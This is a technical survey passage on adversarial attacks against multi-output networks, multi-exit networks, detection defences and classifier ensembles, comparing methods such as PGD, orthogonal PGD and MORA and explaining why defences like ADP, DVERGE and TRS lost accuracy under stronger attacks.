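No full-size FGSM step can fool both outputs, whatever loss it uses. Such a step sets each change to −1 or 1. Output 1 is wrong only if a is 1, and then $m_2 = 1.5 - b$, which is at least 0.5, so output 2 is still correct.

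The hardest-output attack also raises b to 1, which leaves margins of $1 - 3a$ and $a - 0.5$. As a grows, the first margin falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is lowest where they are equal, at a = 0.375. At (0.375, 1) both margins are −0.125 and both outputs are wrong.

| End point | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Any-correct | All-correct | Random choice | More confident output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
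| Summed-loss attack (1, 1) | −2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Hardest-output attack (0.375, 1) | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hardest-output attack does at least as well as the summed-loss attack in every column here, but it isn't stronger in general. The summed-loss attack lowers the averaged answer's margin to −0.75, while the hardest-output attack lowers it only to −0.125. If both outputs started with margins 0.2 higher, the summed-loss attack would still fool the average, but the hardest-output attack would fool neither output nor their average.

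The points that fool both outputs form a small triangle, with a between 1/3 and 1/2 and b above a + 0.5. The triangle covers about 0.35% of the permitted square, so the step size matters a great deal. Starting from the original input, PGD on the maximum with a step size of 0.25 eventually alternates between a = 0.25 and a = 0.5 without entering the triangle. With a step size of 0.125, it reaches (0.375, 1), inside the triangle, after 19 steps. A tester who tried only the larger step size would overestimate the defence's robustness.

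The temperature of the smooth maximum can cause the same mistake. With τ = 0.1, the lowest point of the smooth maximum is at about a = 0.40 and b = 1, where both outputs are wrong. With τ = 1, the lowest point moves to about a = 0.65, where output 2 is right with a margin of 0.15.

### Attacks on networks with several exits

*Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the average and max-average attacks that *NEO-KD* also uses. Its networks compute the exits in order and return the first prediction that is confident enough, which saves computation on easy images.

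With a cross-entropy loss $L_i$ for each of N exits, a single attack maximises one $L_i$. The average attack maximises $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j L_j$, so it is a summed-loss attack. The max-average attack runs all N single attacks and keeps the image with the highest average loss. The average attack could also have reached any of those N images, so a perfect average attack would achieve at least as high an average loss. But PGD does not always find the maximum, and a higher average loss does not necessarily mean more wrong answers.

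Hu and colleagues tested a seven-exit version of ResNet-38, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the accuracy of the answers the network returned.

| Attack | Trained on attacks against the final exit | Trained on the average attack | Trained on the max-average attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final exit alone | 42.74% | 47.52% | 49.82% |
| Second exit alone | 5.58% | 66.67% | 63.11% |
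| Average | 9.14% | 42.09% | 43.32% |
| Max-average | 7.15% | 40.53% | 43.43% |

A tester who attacked only the final exit of the first network would have reported 42.74% accuracy, although attacks on other exits reduced it to less than 10%. The strongest attack targeted the second exit. Many images leave the network early, so an attacker who fools an early exit often doesn't need to fool the later ones.

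The paper takes the lowest accuracy under any of nine attacks as its worst case, which gives 43.32% for the network in the last column. This is more generous than counting an image as lost if any of the nine attacks fools the network on it, because different attacks may succeed on different images. The single-exit ResNet-38 kept 42.29%, so the reported advantage of 1.03 percentage points could disappear under the stricter count. None of the nine attacks includes the exit rule in its loss, although an attacker could try to make an early exit confident enough in a wrong answer for the network to stop there.

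### Giving more weight to the outputs that survive

Equal weights waste effort when some outputs are much harder to fool than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, let the attack adjust the weights as it runs. With $F_i$ as an attack loss that falls as model i gets closer to a mistake, they solve

$$\min_{\delta} \max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \left\lVert w - \tfrac{1}{K} \right\rVert^2$$

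where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Without the last term, all the weight would go to the hardest model, as in the hardest-output attack. The last term pulls the weights towards equality, and a very large γ turns the attack into the plain average. Each round takes one PGD step on the perturbation δ with the weights fixed and then one step on the weights. The paper calls this alternating method APGD, a third meaning of that abbreviation.

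With a perturbation budget of 0.2, attacking the average loss of four MNIST models fooled all four at once on 48.17% of the images. Adjusting the weights raised this to 90.16%. A tester using only the average loss would have reported an any-correct accuracy of about 52%, when the true figure is at most 10%. The average attack left two of the models with accuracies of 41.10% and 35.03%, which the adjusted attack cut to 7.39% and 5.81%. Accuracy rose slightly on the models that were easiest to fool, in one case from 1.05% to 2.47%.

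The weight of one of the hard models rose to 0.45 early in the attack and fell to 0.3 once the attack had made progress against it. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10, where Wang and colleagues report an average relative increase of 17.48% in the success rate. The benefit was largest at moderate budgets.

Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, choose the weights from the angles between the gradients. They start from an older method that takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Unless that average is zero, a small enough step along it makes progress against every output. At the start of the two-margin example, the weights are 5/17 for output 1 and 12/17 for output 2, which give the direction (3/17, 12/17). Moving along it lowers both margins at the same rate.

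In practice, the older method often let one model dominate, and it kept working on models that the attack had already fooled. Bui and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the weights of fooled models:

$$\Omega(w) = \sum_{i\ \text{fooled}} w_i^2 + \frac{1}{u}\left(\sum_{i\ \text{fooled}} w_i\right)^2$$

Here u is the number of models that are still right. The penalty is zero when the fooled models have no weight. The penalty doesn't remove these models from the attack entirely, because the main term still rewards a stronger attack on every model. MORA, an attack on ensembles that average or vote, also reweights the members.

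For a per-pixel limit, the algorithm moves along the sign of the combined gradient, as ordinary PGD does. Taking the sign can undo the guarantee of progress against every output. In the two-margin example, the direction (3/17, 12/17) becomes (1, 1), which raises a and b equally and leaves $m_2$ unchanged.

Reweighting can help only with outputs included in the loss. *What's in the box?!* (2021) studies models trained so that adversarial examples for one tend not to fool another. Attacking all four models of one set together reduced the accuracy of each to nearly zero, but a model left out of the attack stayed highly accurate on the altered images. A tester who omits an output from the loss may therefore mistake its high accuracy for robustness.

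### When the gradients conflict

In the two-margin example, the outputs disagree about a. The summed-loss attack follows output 1, whose gradient is three times as large for that change. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, call this gradient domination and found it in attacks on real ensembles. The usual attack adds up the members' gradients and then takes the sign:

$$\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_i \nabla_x L_i\right)$$

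Their main alternative takes the sign of each gradient first, so that every member has one vote per pixel:

$$\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_i)\right)$$

If three members have gradients of +10, −1 and −1 at some pixel, the usual attack brightens the pixel, while the majority vote darkens it. A stricter variant changes only pixels where all members agree on the gradient's sign. It worked less well as members were added, because they all agreed less often.

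Ravikumar and colleagues tested these attacks on ensembles that decide by majority vote. Voting on each pixel multiplied the success rate by up to 1.56 without extra computation. The advantage was largest at small budgets, and at about 0.03 the other attacks were nearly as successful. That is close to the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the choice between these methods may matter little at that budget for similar ensembles.

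Giving each output an equal vote prevents a large gradient from dominating, but opposing votes can cancel. In the two-margin example, the votes on *a* cancel, so the attack raises only *b* and stops at (0, 1). Output 2 is wrong there, but output 1 still has its original margin of 1. The stricter variant never moves, because the votes match for neither *a* nor *b*.

#### Selective and orthogonal steps

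An attacker can also work on one output at a time, switching to another as soon as the current one is wrong. Carlini (2020) used an early form of this idea in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*. The defence's detector rejects any image whose internal activations resemble a pattern planted during training. A successful perturbation must therefore fool both the classifier and the detector, which is the same problem as fooling two outputs.

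Carlini first combined the two aims, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, into a weighted sum. A weight of 8 on the detector worked, while 5 was too small and 10 was too large. This attack reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46. The AUC is the probability that the detector finds a random adversarial image more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Carlini then alternated between the two aims and kept the steps against the classifier from making the image easier to detect, which reduced the AUC to 0.02. The defence's designers responded by adding randomness and further layers.

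Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) developed this into two general attacks in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They describe the weighted sum's fault as perturbation waste, where the attack uses up its budget increasing an already fooled detector's confidence while the classifier still gives the right answer. A single fixed weight may not work at all, because the weight needed early in the search can differ from the one needed at the end.

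At each step, the selective attack follows the classifier's gradient if the classifier does not yet give the answer the attacker wants, and the detector's gradient if it does. This avoids taking steps towards a goal it has already reached. But if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, a step towards one goal undoes part of the progress towards the other.

The orthogonal attack removes the conflicting part. If $g_1$ is the gradient for the chosen goal and $g_2$ the gradient for the other, it steps along

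$$g_1^{\perp} = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

This direction is at right angles to $g_2$, so a small step along it leaves the other loss almost unchanged. (The formula printed in the paper has the projection the wrong way round, although the text describes the right operation.)

In the two-margin example, with steps of 0.125, a selective attack needs 19 steps to reach (0.375, 1), while an attack with orthogonal steps needs 8. The selective attack works on output 1 whenever that output is right, and on output 2 otherwise. Each step against output 2 raises b but also lowers a, which makes output 1 right again, so the attack has to fool output 1 again each time. The orthogonal attack first raises a and b together, which lowers $m_1$ without changing $m_2$. After three such steps output 1 is wrong, and five more steps that change only b finish the attack.

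Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detection defences. They set the detector to reject 5% of clean images, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong class and the detector did not flag the image. The table shows success rates at a small budget of 0.01, next to the rates from the defences' own papers.

| Defence | Rate in the defence's paper | Selective attack | Orthogonal attack |
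|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis detector | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

The orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four defences at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The steganalysis result is weaker evidence than the others, because the attackers rebuilt that defence and replaced its original classifier with a small neural network. For the other three, they used the designers' code or models.

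Orthogonal steps were much worse than selective ones against Dense Layer Analysis at the small budget, so a tester should try both. The paper advises against applying the attack blindly to new defences. With more than two outputs, the tester also has to decide which gradients to remove, and removing more of them may leave less of the chosen gradient.

### Attacking a set of classifiers as a game

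Sometimes no single perturbation fools every output. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, therefore let the attacker choose at random among several perturbations. They treat the attack as a game in which a defender picks a classifier and an attacker picks a perturbation, neither knowing the other's choice. The attacker wants the probabilities that make even the best classifier fail as often as possible:

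$$\max_{q} \min_{c} \Pr_{\delta \sim q}\left[c(x+\delta) \neq y\right]$$

Suppose one perturbation fools only output 1 and another fools only output 2, as for group D in the invented table of 100 images. An attacker who picks between them at random with equal probability fools each output half the time, so a defender who always uses the same output gets at most 50% accuracy on that image. Any-correct accuracy is still 100%, because one output is always right. Choosing at random therefore helps the attacker only if the defender must pick an output without knowing which perturbation was used.

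The attack finds its probabilities in rounds:

1. Give every classifier the same weight.
2. Find the perturbation that does most damage to the weighted set. For neural networks, this means running PGD on a weighted sum of clipped margins.
3. Reduce the weight of the classifiers that this perturbation fooled, so that the survivors count for more in the next round.
4. After the last round, choose at random among all the perturbations found.

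The clipping in step 2 stops a classifier that is already wrong from influencing the direction of the steps. In the two-margin example, the clipped sum $\max(m_1, 0) + \max(m_2, 0)$ is 0.5 at (1, 1), where the ordinary summed-loss attack stops, and zero at (0.375, 1). For linear two-class classifiers, Perdomo and Singer prove that PGD on the clipped sum gets arbitrarily close to its lowest value, which is zero if some permitted perturbation fools every classifier. Attacking the averaged ensemble has no such guarantee, because classifiers that are already wrong still influence the steps and the ensemble can fail while several of its members are still right.

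#### What the hardness result covers

With $n$ linear classifiers and $k$ classes, there are up to $k^n$ combinations of answers, each corresponding to a convex region of inputs. An attacker can check each region in polynomial time, so the exact attack is feasible for a small fixed number of classifiers if there are few classes. Five classifiers with three classes give at most 243 regions. With 1,000 classes, they give up to $10^{15}$, which is too many to check in practice even though $k^n$ is polynomial in $k$ for fixed $n$.

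Perdomo and Singer show that a version of the problem is NP-complete, even for linear two-class classifiers, if the number of classifiers can grow with the input size. No known method solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Their proof starts from the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ add up to a target B. Classifier i uses only the i-th input value, and the defender picks it with probability $p_i$. The original input lies so close to every decision boundary that the attacker can fool any chosen group of classifiers. The defender's error rate is then the sum of that group's probabilities, so finding a perturbation with an error rate of exactly B solves the subset-sum problem.

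This proof concerns hitting an exact error rate, whereas an attacker wants the highest one. In the proof's construction, the highest rate is easy to reach because the attacker can fool every classifier. A different result supports the broader claim that the best attack is hard to find. Fooling as many linear classifiers as possible has the same form as finding the largest group of linear inequalities that can all hold at once, which is known to be NP-hard.

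An easier question is whether one perturbation can fool every linear two-class classifier in a set. Each classifier is wrong on one side of a flat boundary, so the perturbations that fool all of them form a convex set, which standard methods can search efficiently. A tester can therefore compute any-correct accuracy efficiently for these classifiers, while the worst case for random choice may be intractable. Neural networks have curved boundaries, and no comparable guarantee holds for either score.

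#### Results on real classifiers

Perdomo and Singer attacked five standard ImageNet networks with different architectures, using 100 images that all five classified correctly. For each image, they took the accuracy of the network that did best on it, then averaged over the images. When an attack uses one perturbation per image, this average is the any-correct score.

The any-correct score was 99% under the best attack on an individual network, 55% under an attack on the averaged ensemble, and 36% after one round of PGD on the clipped sum. After 30 rounds, the random mixture gave 24.2%, but this isn't an any-correct score, since different networks may be correct on different perturbations in the mixture. The loss may not explain the whole gap between 55% and 36%, because the ensemble attack used a different optimiser, with a default of 5 steps compared with 40 for PGD.

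An approximate attack can miss a lot. On linear classifiers for three MNIST digits, the mixture built with PGD left 52% accuracy, while the mixture built from exact solutions left 16.8%. The exact method works only on linear classifiers, so anyone testing neural networks has to rely on PGD and cannot measure how far it falls short. Dbouk and Shanbhag's ARC attack, designed for ensembles that pick a member at random, instead works through the members one at a time.

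### Do extra tasks make a network more robust?

Some networks have outputs that predict different things about the same image, such as how far away each pixel is and what kind of object it shows. Any-correct scoring makes no sense for them because each output has its own right answer. But attackers can still target one output or all of them, and the choice affects how robust the network appears.

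Mao and colleagues argued in 2020 that training a network on more tasks makes it more robust, especially when the tasks are unrelated. Their theorem concerns small perturbations that target all tasks at once. If the tasks' gradients are independent and of similar size, they partly cancel, and the average of M gradients is only about $1/\sqrt{M}$ as long as a single one. A small step then raises the average loss by less, which can happen even if each output is as fragile as before when attacked alone.

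*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* tests the earlier finding on 935 networks trained on combinations of 11 tasks. Each network has a shared first part and a separate decoder for each task. The finding held under one measure of perturbation size but not under another. When the attack targeted a single task, 80% of the multi-task networks built on two larger architectures were more vulnerable than networks trained on that task alone. The paper also derives a bound on how much a new task adds to the joint vulnerability. The bound depends on the fragility of the new task and of the most fragile existing task, not on the number of tasks.

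In the paper's results for depth estimation, the measured benefit depends on the attack. Each number is the increase in the depth error relative to the error on clean images, so 5.61 means the error grew by 561%. The auxiliary task is segmentation, which labels each pixel with a type of object. For the last column, the designers tuned how much each task counts during training.

| Attack | Depth alone | With segmentation, equal weights | With segmentation, tuned weights |
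|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on both tasks | – | 1.99 | 0.56 |
| PGD on depth only | 5.61 | 5.74 | 1.25 |
| Weighted attack (WGD) | 13.57 | 12.86 | 12.66 |
| Auto-PGD | 23.88 | 17.17 | 18.27 |

The joint attack on both tasks did less harm to depth because it had to split one perturbation between two losses. A tester who used it would see the depth error grow by 1.99 instead of 5.61 and might conclude that segmentation had made depth estimation far more robust. An attack on depth alone removes this apparent gain.

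Tuned weights seemed to help even when PGD attacked depth alone, raising the error by 1.25 instead of the 5.74 seen with equal weights. This advantage vanished under Auto-PGD, which raised the error by 17.17 with equal weights and by 18.27 with tuned ones. The paper's own attack, WGD, adjusts the weight of each task at every step so that it also damages tasks with a small share of the joint loss. Under WGD, there was almost no difference between the two networks. The paper attributes the apparent gain under PGD to gradient masking.

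Adding segmentation still helped against Auto-PGD, which raised the depth error by 23.88 when the network had learned only depth. The paper concludes that carefully chosen extra tasks can improve robustness and states that every main task had at least one helpful partner. Its Auto-PGD results contradict the second claim for occluded-edge detection, where the error grew by 81.77 when the network was trained on that task alone and by at least 135.4 with any of the four partners at equal weights.

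## How robust are ensembles that average or vote?

The same perturbation often fools separately trained networks, so averaging them adds little robustness. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) averaged eight ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. A PGD attack with a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one, cut the ensemble's accuracy from 94.4% to 2.8%.

Several training methods therefore make the members differ more from one another. Against strong attacks, the best of the four methods below keeps more than half its accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.01, but only about 2% at 0.03.

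### Four ways to make members differ

#### ADP: different second choices

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) makes the members disagree about the wrong classes. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, remove the true class from each member's list of probabilities and scale the rest to a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity of the ensemble is

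$$D = \det(M^\top M)$$

D is the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 0 if two of them coincide and 1 if they are all at right angles. Training rewards both a high log D and a high entropy of the averaged prediction. Without the entropy term, each member does best by giving the true class a probability of 1, which leaves nothing to diversify.

With three members and ten classes, the ideal solution divides the nine wrong classes into three groups. For a picture of a dog, one member might give "dog" 0.7 and "car", "frog" and "ship" 0.1 each, while another gives "dog" 0.7 and "plane", "truck" and "cat" 0.1 each. Pang and colleagues expected an adversarial example for one member to transfer less easily to the others.

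#### GAL: different gradients

Gradient alignment loss (GAL) works on the directions in which an attacker would move. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compute the cosine between the loss gradients of each pair of members. A cosine of 1 means that the same small change hurts both equally directly, and −1 means that whatever hurts one helps the other. Training penalises a smooth version of the largest cosine:

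$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\left(\cos(\nabla_x L_a, \nabla_x L_b)\right)$$

The gradients of more than two members cannot all point in opposite directions. With N members, at least one pair has a cosine of −1/(N − 1) or more, which is −0.25 for the five-member ensembles that Kariyappa and Qureshi tested. They also had to replace the usual ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs, with a leaky version, because ReLU left so many zeros in the gradients that the penalty could not train the network.

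#### DVERGE: different features

DVERGE starts from the idea that networks rely partly on patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person. It finds such patterns in one member and trains the others to ignore them:

1. Take two training images, for example a dog and a cat.
2. Use PGD to alter the cat slightly until one member's internal activations resemble those it has for the dog.
3. Train every other member to label the altered picture "cat".
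4. Repeat with each member in turn as the source.

This resembles adversarial training, but each member learns from the others' adversarial examples and never from its own. Each member can therefore keep its own fragile features as long as they differ from the others', which helps its accuracy on clean images.

#### TRS: different gradients and smooth models

According to *TRS* (2021), giving models different gradients is not enough to stop attacks from transferring between them. Two zigzag decision boundaries can run side by side and still be at right angles almost everywhere, so a perturbation that crosses one also crosses the other. The paper's method, transferability reduced smooth training, also keeps the gradients small throughout a neighbourhood of each image.

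The paper proves a limit on how often a targeted attack that fools one model also fools a second. For perturbations of Euclidean size at most ε, and provided the denominator is positive, the probability is at most

$$\frac{\xi_1 + \xi_2}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the models' average losses on clean images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either gives for the attacker's target class. B limits the length of the gradients, β limits how fast they change, and S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients. The bracket falls only from 2 to 1.71 when the gradients go from identical (S = 1) to at right angles (S = 0). Halving B halves the whole middle term, so smoothness can matter more than direction.

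The experimental results support this. A version trained only to have gradients at right angles kept 56.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with a budget of 0.02, but 0.0% under 50 steps of PGD with half that budget.

#### What the designers claimed

The robustness claims are based on different attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the real one. This is much easier to resist than a white-box attack.

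| Method | Members | White-box accuracy claimed, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy claimed under transfer attacks, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 48.4% | – |
| GAL | 5 | – | 50.0% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 56.5% | 65.0% |
| TRS | not compared here | 50.5% | – |

Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed only that GAL resists transfer attacks, so a successful white-box attack on it does not contradict them. Yang and colleagues describe white-box robustness as a secondary aim of DVERGE and report that its white-box accuracy falls to 10.7% at a perturbation size of 0.03.

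### How the decision rule affects the attack

All four methods average the members' probabilities. A defence could instead count the same members' votes or average their logits, the raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. These three rules can give different answers. The table shows three invented sets of five members choosing between two classes. Each margin is a difference in logits.

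| Members' margins | Vote | Average probability of the true class | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 5, 5 | Wrong, 2 to 3 | 0.68, right | 1.94, right |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, −10 | Right, 4 to 1 | 0.58, right | −1.2, wrong |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −4, −4 | Right, 3 to 2 | 0.38, wrong | −1.3, wrong |

In the last two rows, the ensemble is wrong although most of its members are right. A few high-confidence mistakes can outweigh several low-confidence correct answers. Averaging logits puts no limit on how much one member can contribute, while averaging probabilities limits each member's contribution to a number between 0 and 1. A vote ignores confidence, so an attacker only has to move the input just across the decision boundaries of a majority of members. Any-correct scoring would count all three rows as correct.

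In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) tested ensembles of eight members and found that fooling three was often enough to fool an ensemble that averaged probabilities, and fooling two if it averaged logits. If the ensemble votes, at least half the members must be wrong.

#### Why probabilities and votes spoil gradients

When an ensemble averages probabilities, the attacker's gradient passes through each member's softmax. With two classes, a member with margin m gives the true class the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, which changes with m at the rate $p(1-p)$. At a margin of 1 the rate is 0.197. At a margin of 10 it is 0.000045, because the softmax is saturated, with p very close to 1.

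The attack therefore gives the first member over 4,000 times as much weight as the second, an extreme case of gradient domination. It may need to fool the second member too, but the gradient provides almost no information about how to do so. Averaging logits avoids the problem because each member's margin counts equally, however large it is.

A vote has no useful gradient at all. It stays constant until a member changes its answer and then jumps. An attacker can replace it with a smooth stand-in by dividing the logits by a small temperature τ before the softmax:

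$$\mathrm{softvote}(z) = \mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)$$

Yu and colleagues use τ = 0.1, which makes the stand-in close to a real vote. But it also turns a margin of 1 into a margin of 10, so the stand-in saturates even sooner than ordinary probabilities do. A higher temperature gives better gradients but approximates the vote less closely.

### MORA step by step

MORA, the model-reweighing attack, avoids both problems by using the members' logits directly. It keeps the ensemble's output in the loss because that output determines whether the attack succeeds.

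**Member weights.** MORA first estimates how much the ensemble's margin would fall if one member's margin fell slightly. For an ensemble of M members that averages probabilities or votes, the weight of a member that is still right is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\tau M}\, s_r\,(1 + s_y - s_r), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)$$

where y is the true class and r its strongest rival. A member that is already wrong gets a weight of zero. If the ensemble averages logits, every member that is still right gets the same weight.

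MORA takes nearly the opposite approach to the hardest-output attack. It focuses more on members whose predictions are easy to change, because an ensemble that averages or votes can fail before all its members do.

With a temperature of τ = 1, the weights would have the same fault as the averaged probabilities, because a member with a margin of 1 would get over 4,000 times the weight of one with a margin of 10. With τ = 5, it gets only 2.4 times the weight. Yu and colleagues compute these weights with τ = 5 for averaged probabilities and τ = 10 for votes. The stand-in for the vote has a separate temperature of 0.1.

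**Normalisation.** MORA adds up the weighted logits and divides the total by its own margin, so that the true class leads its rival by exactly 1:

$$\mathrm{norm}(z) = \frac{z}{z_y - z_r}$$

It treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the margin would always be 1 and its gradient would be zero. With two classes, a margin of 1 gives the true class a probability of 0.73, which is well away from saturation. If the true class is no longer ahead, the function returns zero.

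**Mixing.** The attack loss is the cross-entropy of a mixture:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\left(\beta\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_m \lambda_m z_m\Big) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{norm}(z_E),\; y\right)$$

Here $z_E$ is the ensemble's output under its actual decision rule. At β = 0 the attack uses only this output, and at β = 1 it uses only the weighted members. The ensemble part can make a member that is already wrong more wrong, which can help against an ensemble that averages. The member weights never do this.

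The attack searches by following the sign of the gradient at each step, as in PGD. The step size starts at 2ε and shrinks towards zero along a cosine curve, and each step also carries over some of the previous movement. The attack stops as soon as the ensemble gives a wrong answer. The basic version runs 100 steps for each of five values of β from 0 to 1. The strongest version adds 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with β = 0.5, for a total of 1,400 steps.

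#### Which parts of MORA matter

Yu and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The table shows the accuracy of a five-member DVERGE ensemble at a budget of 0.01. Each row adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | Averaged probabilities | Votes | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with five restarts | 58.13% | 49.59% | 51.28% |
| Adding momentum, early stopping and shrinking steps | 50.71% | 40.85% | 49.93% |
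| Adding members' logits and normalisation | 41.02% | 43.87% | 49.63% |
| Adding member weights | 39.98% | 34.94% | 49.65% |
| Adding nine target classes | 39.50% | 34.46% | 49.59% |

For ensembles that average probabilities, most of the gain from MORA's own ideas came from using the members' logits, which bypasses the softmax. Weighting the members lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. For ensembles that vote, the weights were essential, and using logits without them made the attack slightly weaker. For ensembles that average logits, all the additions together lowered accuracy by less than two points.

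Under the full attack, averaging logits is about ten points better than averaging probabilities. Averaging probabilities looks like the most robust rule under plain PGD, but largely because of a fault in that attack. In Yu and colleagues' other tests, too, averaging logits was usually the most robust choice and voting the least. The first row of the invented ensembles shows one likely reason why voting does worse: two confident members that are right can outweigh three that are barely wrong when outputs are averaged, but they lose the vote.

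### What remains of the four defences

Yu and colleagues attacked ensembles of three, five and eight small ResNet-20 networks on the CIFAR-10 test set. They used the designers' trained networks for ADP, GAL and DVERGE, but none were available for TRS, so they trained their own from the published code. The table gives accuracies for the eight-network ensembles when their members' probabilities are averaged.

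| Defence | MORA, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.02 | MORA, ε = 0.02 | MORA, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 1.32% | 3.04% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GAL | 27.44% | 10.75% | 8.71% | 2.97% | 0.17% |
| DVERGE | 55.57% | 26.66% | 22.98% | 16.94% | 2.34% |
| TRS, retrained | 15.64% | 1.71% | 1.50% | 0.97% | 0.02% |

The MORA columns show results for its strongest version. Against DVERGE at 0.02, this version lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points more than PGD and six more than AutoAttack. AutoAttack used up to 4,900 steps per image, three and a half times as many as MORA, so more computation alone does not explain the difference.

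Judging by these attacks, DVERGE did gain real resistance to small perturbations. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, its accuracy was 59.13% under PGD and still 55.57% under the strongest attack, while an ordinary ensemble has almost no accuracy left. The gain disappears quickly as the budget grows.

Yu and colleagues' results for TRS are weak evidence about the original defence, because the networks they retrained were probably much weaker than the originals. *TRS* reported 50.5% accuracy under PGD at 0.01, but the retrained three-member version had only 14.01% under Yu and colleagues' PGD, before they tried MORA. The retrained networks also classified only about 70% of clean images correctly.

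### ADP, EMPIR and error-correcting codes

Two years before MORA, Tramèr and colleagues broke ADP with mostly standard tools. ADP's designers had attacked it with ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget ε. Together, these steps can move a pixel by at most ε, but a pixel that starts at one edge of the permitted range may need to move 2ε to reach the other. Many runs therefore could not reach the best perturbation.

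At a budget of 0.01, Tramèr and colleagues lowered ADP's accuracy in stages:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

The last attack, by Brendel, Bethge and colleagues, starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. PGD starts near the original and moves outwards, so the two attacks tend to fail on different images.

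One of the warning signs that Tramèr and colleagues list is weaker than it looks. They found it suspicious that ADP kept 30.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.02 while an adversarially trained ensemble kept 27.8%. These figures from Pang and colleagues' results come from different attacks. Under the same PGD attack, the adversarially trained ensemble did better than ADP, with 32.8%. The attack on ADP still succeeded.

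EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision. One uses full precision, and the other two round their activations to 2 bits and their weights to 4 and 2 bits respectively. Rounding has no useful gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues kept the approximation already in the designers' code, replaced the vote with the average of the three probability vectors and ran 100 steps of PGD. EMPIR's accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, whereas its designers had reported 13.5% at the much larger budget of 0.1.

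The averaged loss did not match EMPIR's decision rule, because an attack needs to fool only two of the three networks. Tramèr and colleagues knew this but tried the simplest loss first. It worked because the networks were weak enough that the attack did not need a better-matched loss. The same loss could fail against a stronger voting ensemble, so its success here does not make it a reliable test.

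The defence with error-correcting output codes had a reported accuracy of 57% at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure cannot be its true robust accuracy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey rectangle, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.

The fault was in how the code combined the members. It used a sigmoid function to map each member's output to between 0 and 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and then took another logarithm for the attack loss. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and attacked the margin instead, which reduced accuracy to less than 20% at 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and accepted any successful image found along the way, which reduced accuracy to less than 5%.

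None of these defences gained much from having several members, because each member was easy to fool and the attacks could fool enough of them together. He, Wei and colleagues had similarly concluded in 2017 that ensembles of weak defences are not strong. Tramèr and colleagues do not rule out that some version of these methods could help, but ask designers to support such a claim with a strong adaptive attack.

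### Ensembles of members that are already robust

A more promising design uses members that resist attacks on their own, usually through adversarial training. *LOTOS* (2024), which presents a method for training ensembles, notes that more recent work has tried to strengthen existing methods this way.

Yang and colleagues compared the options with eight members each, using 50 steps of PGD from five random starts on 1,000 test images.

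| Training | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 56.5% | 26.3% | 10.7% |
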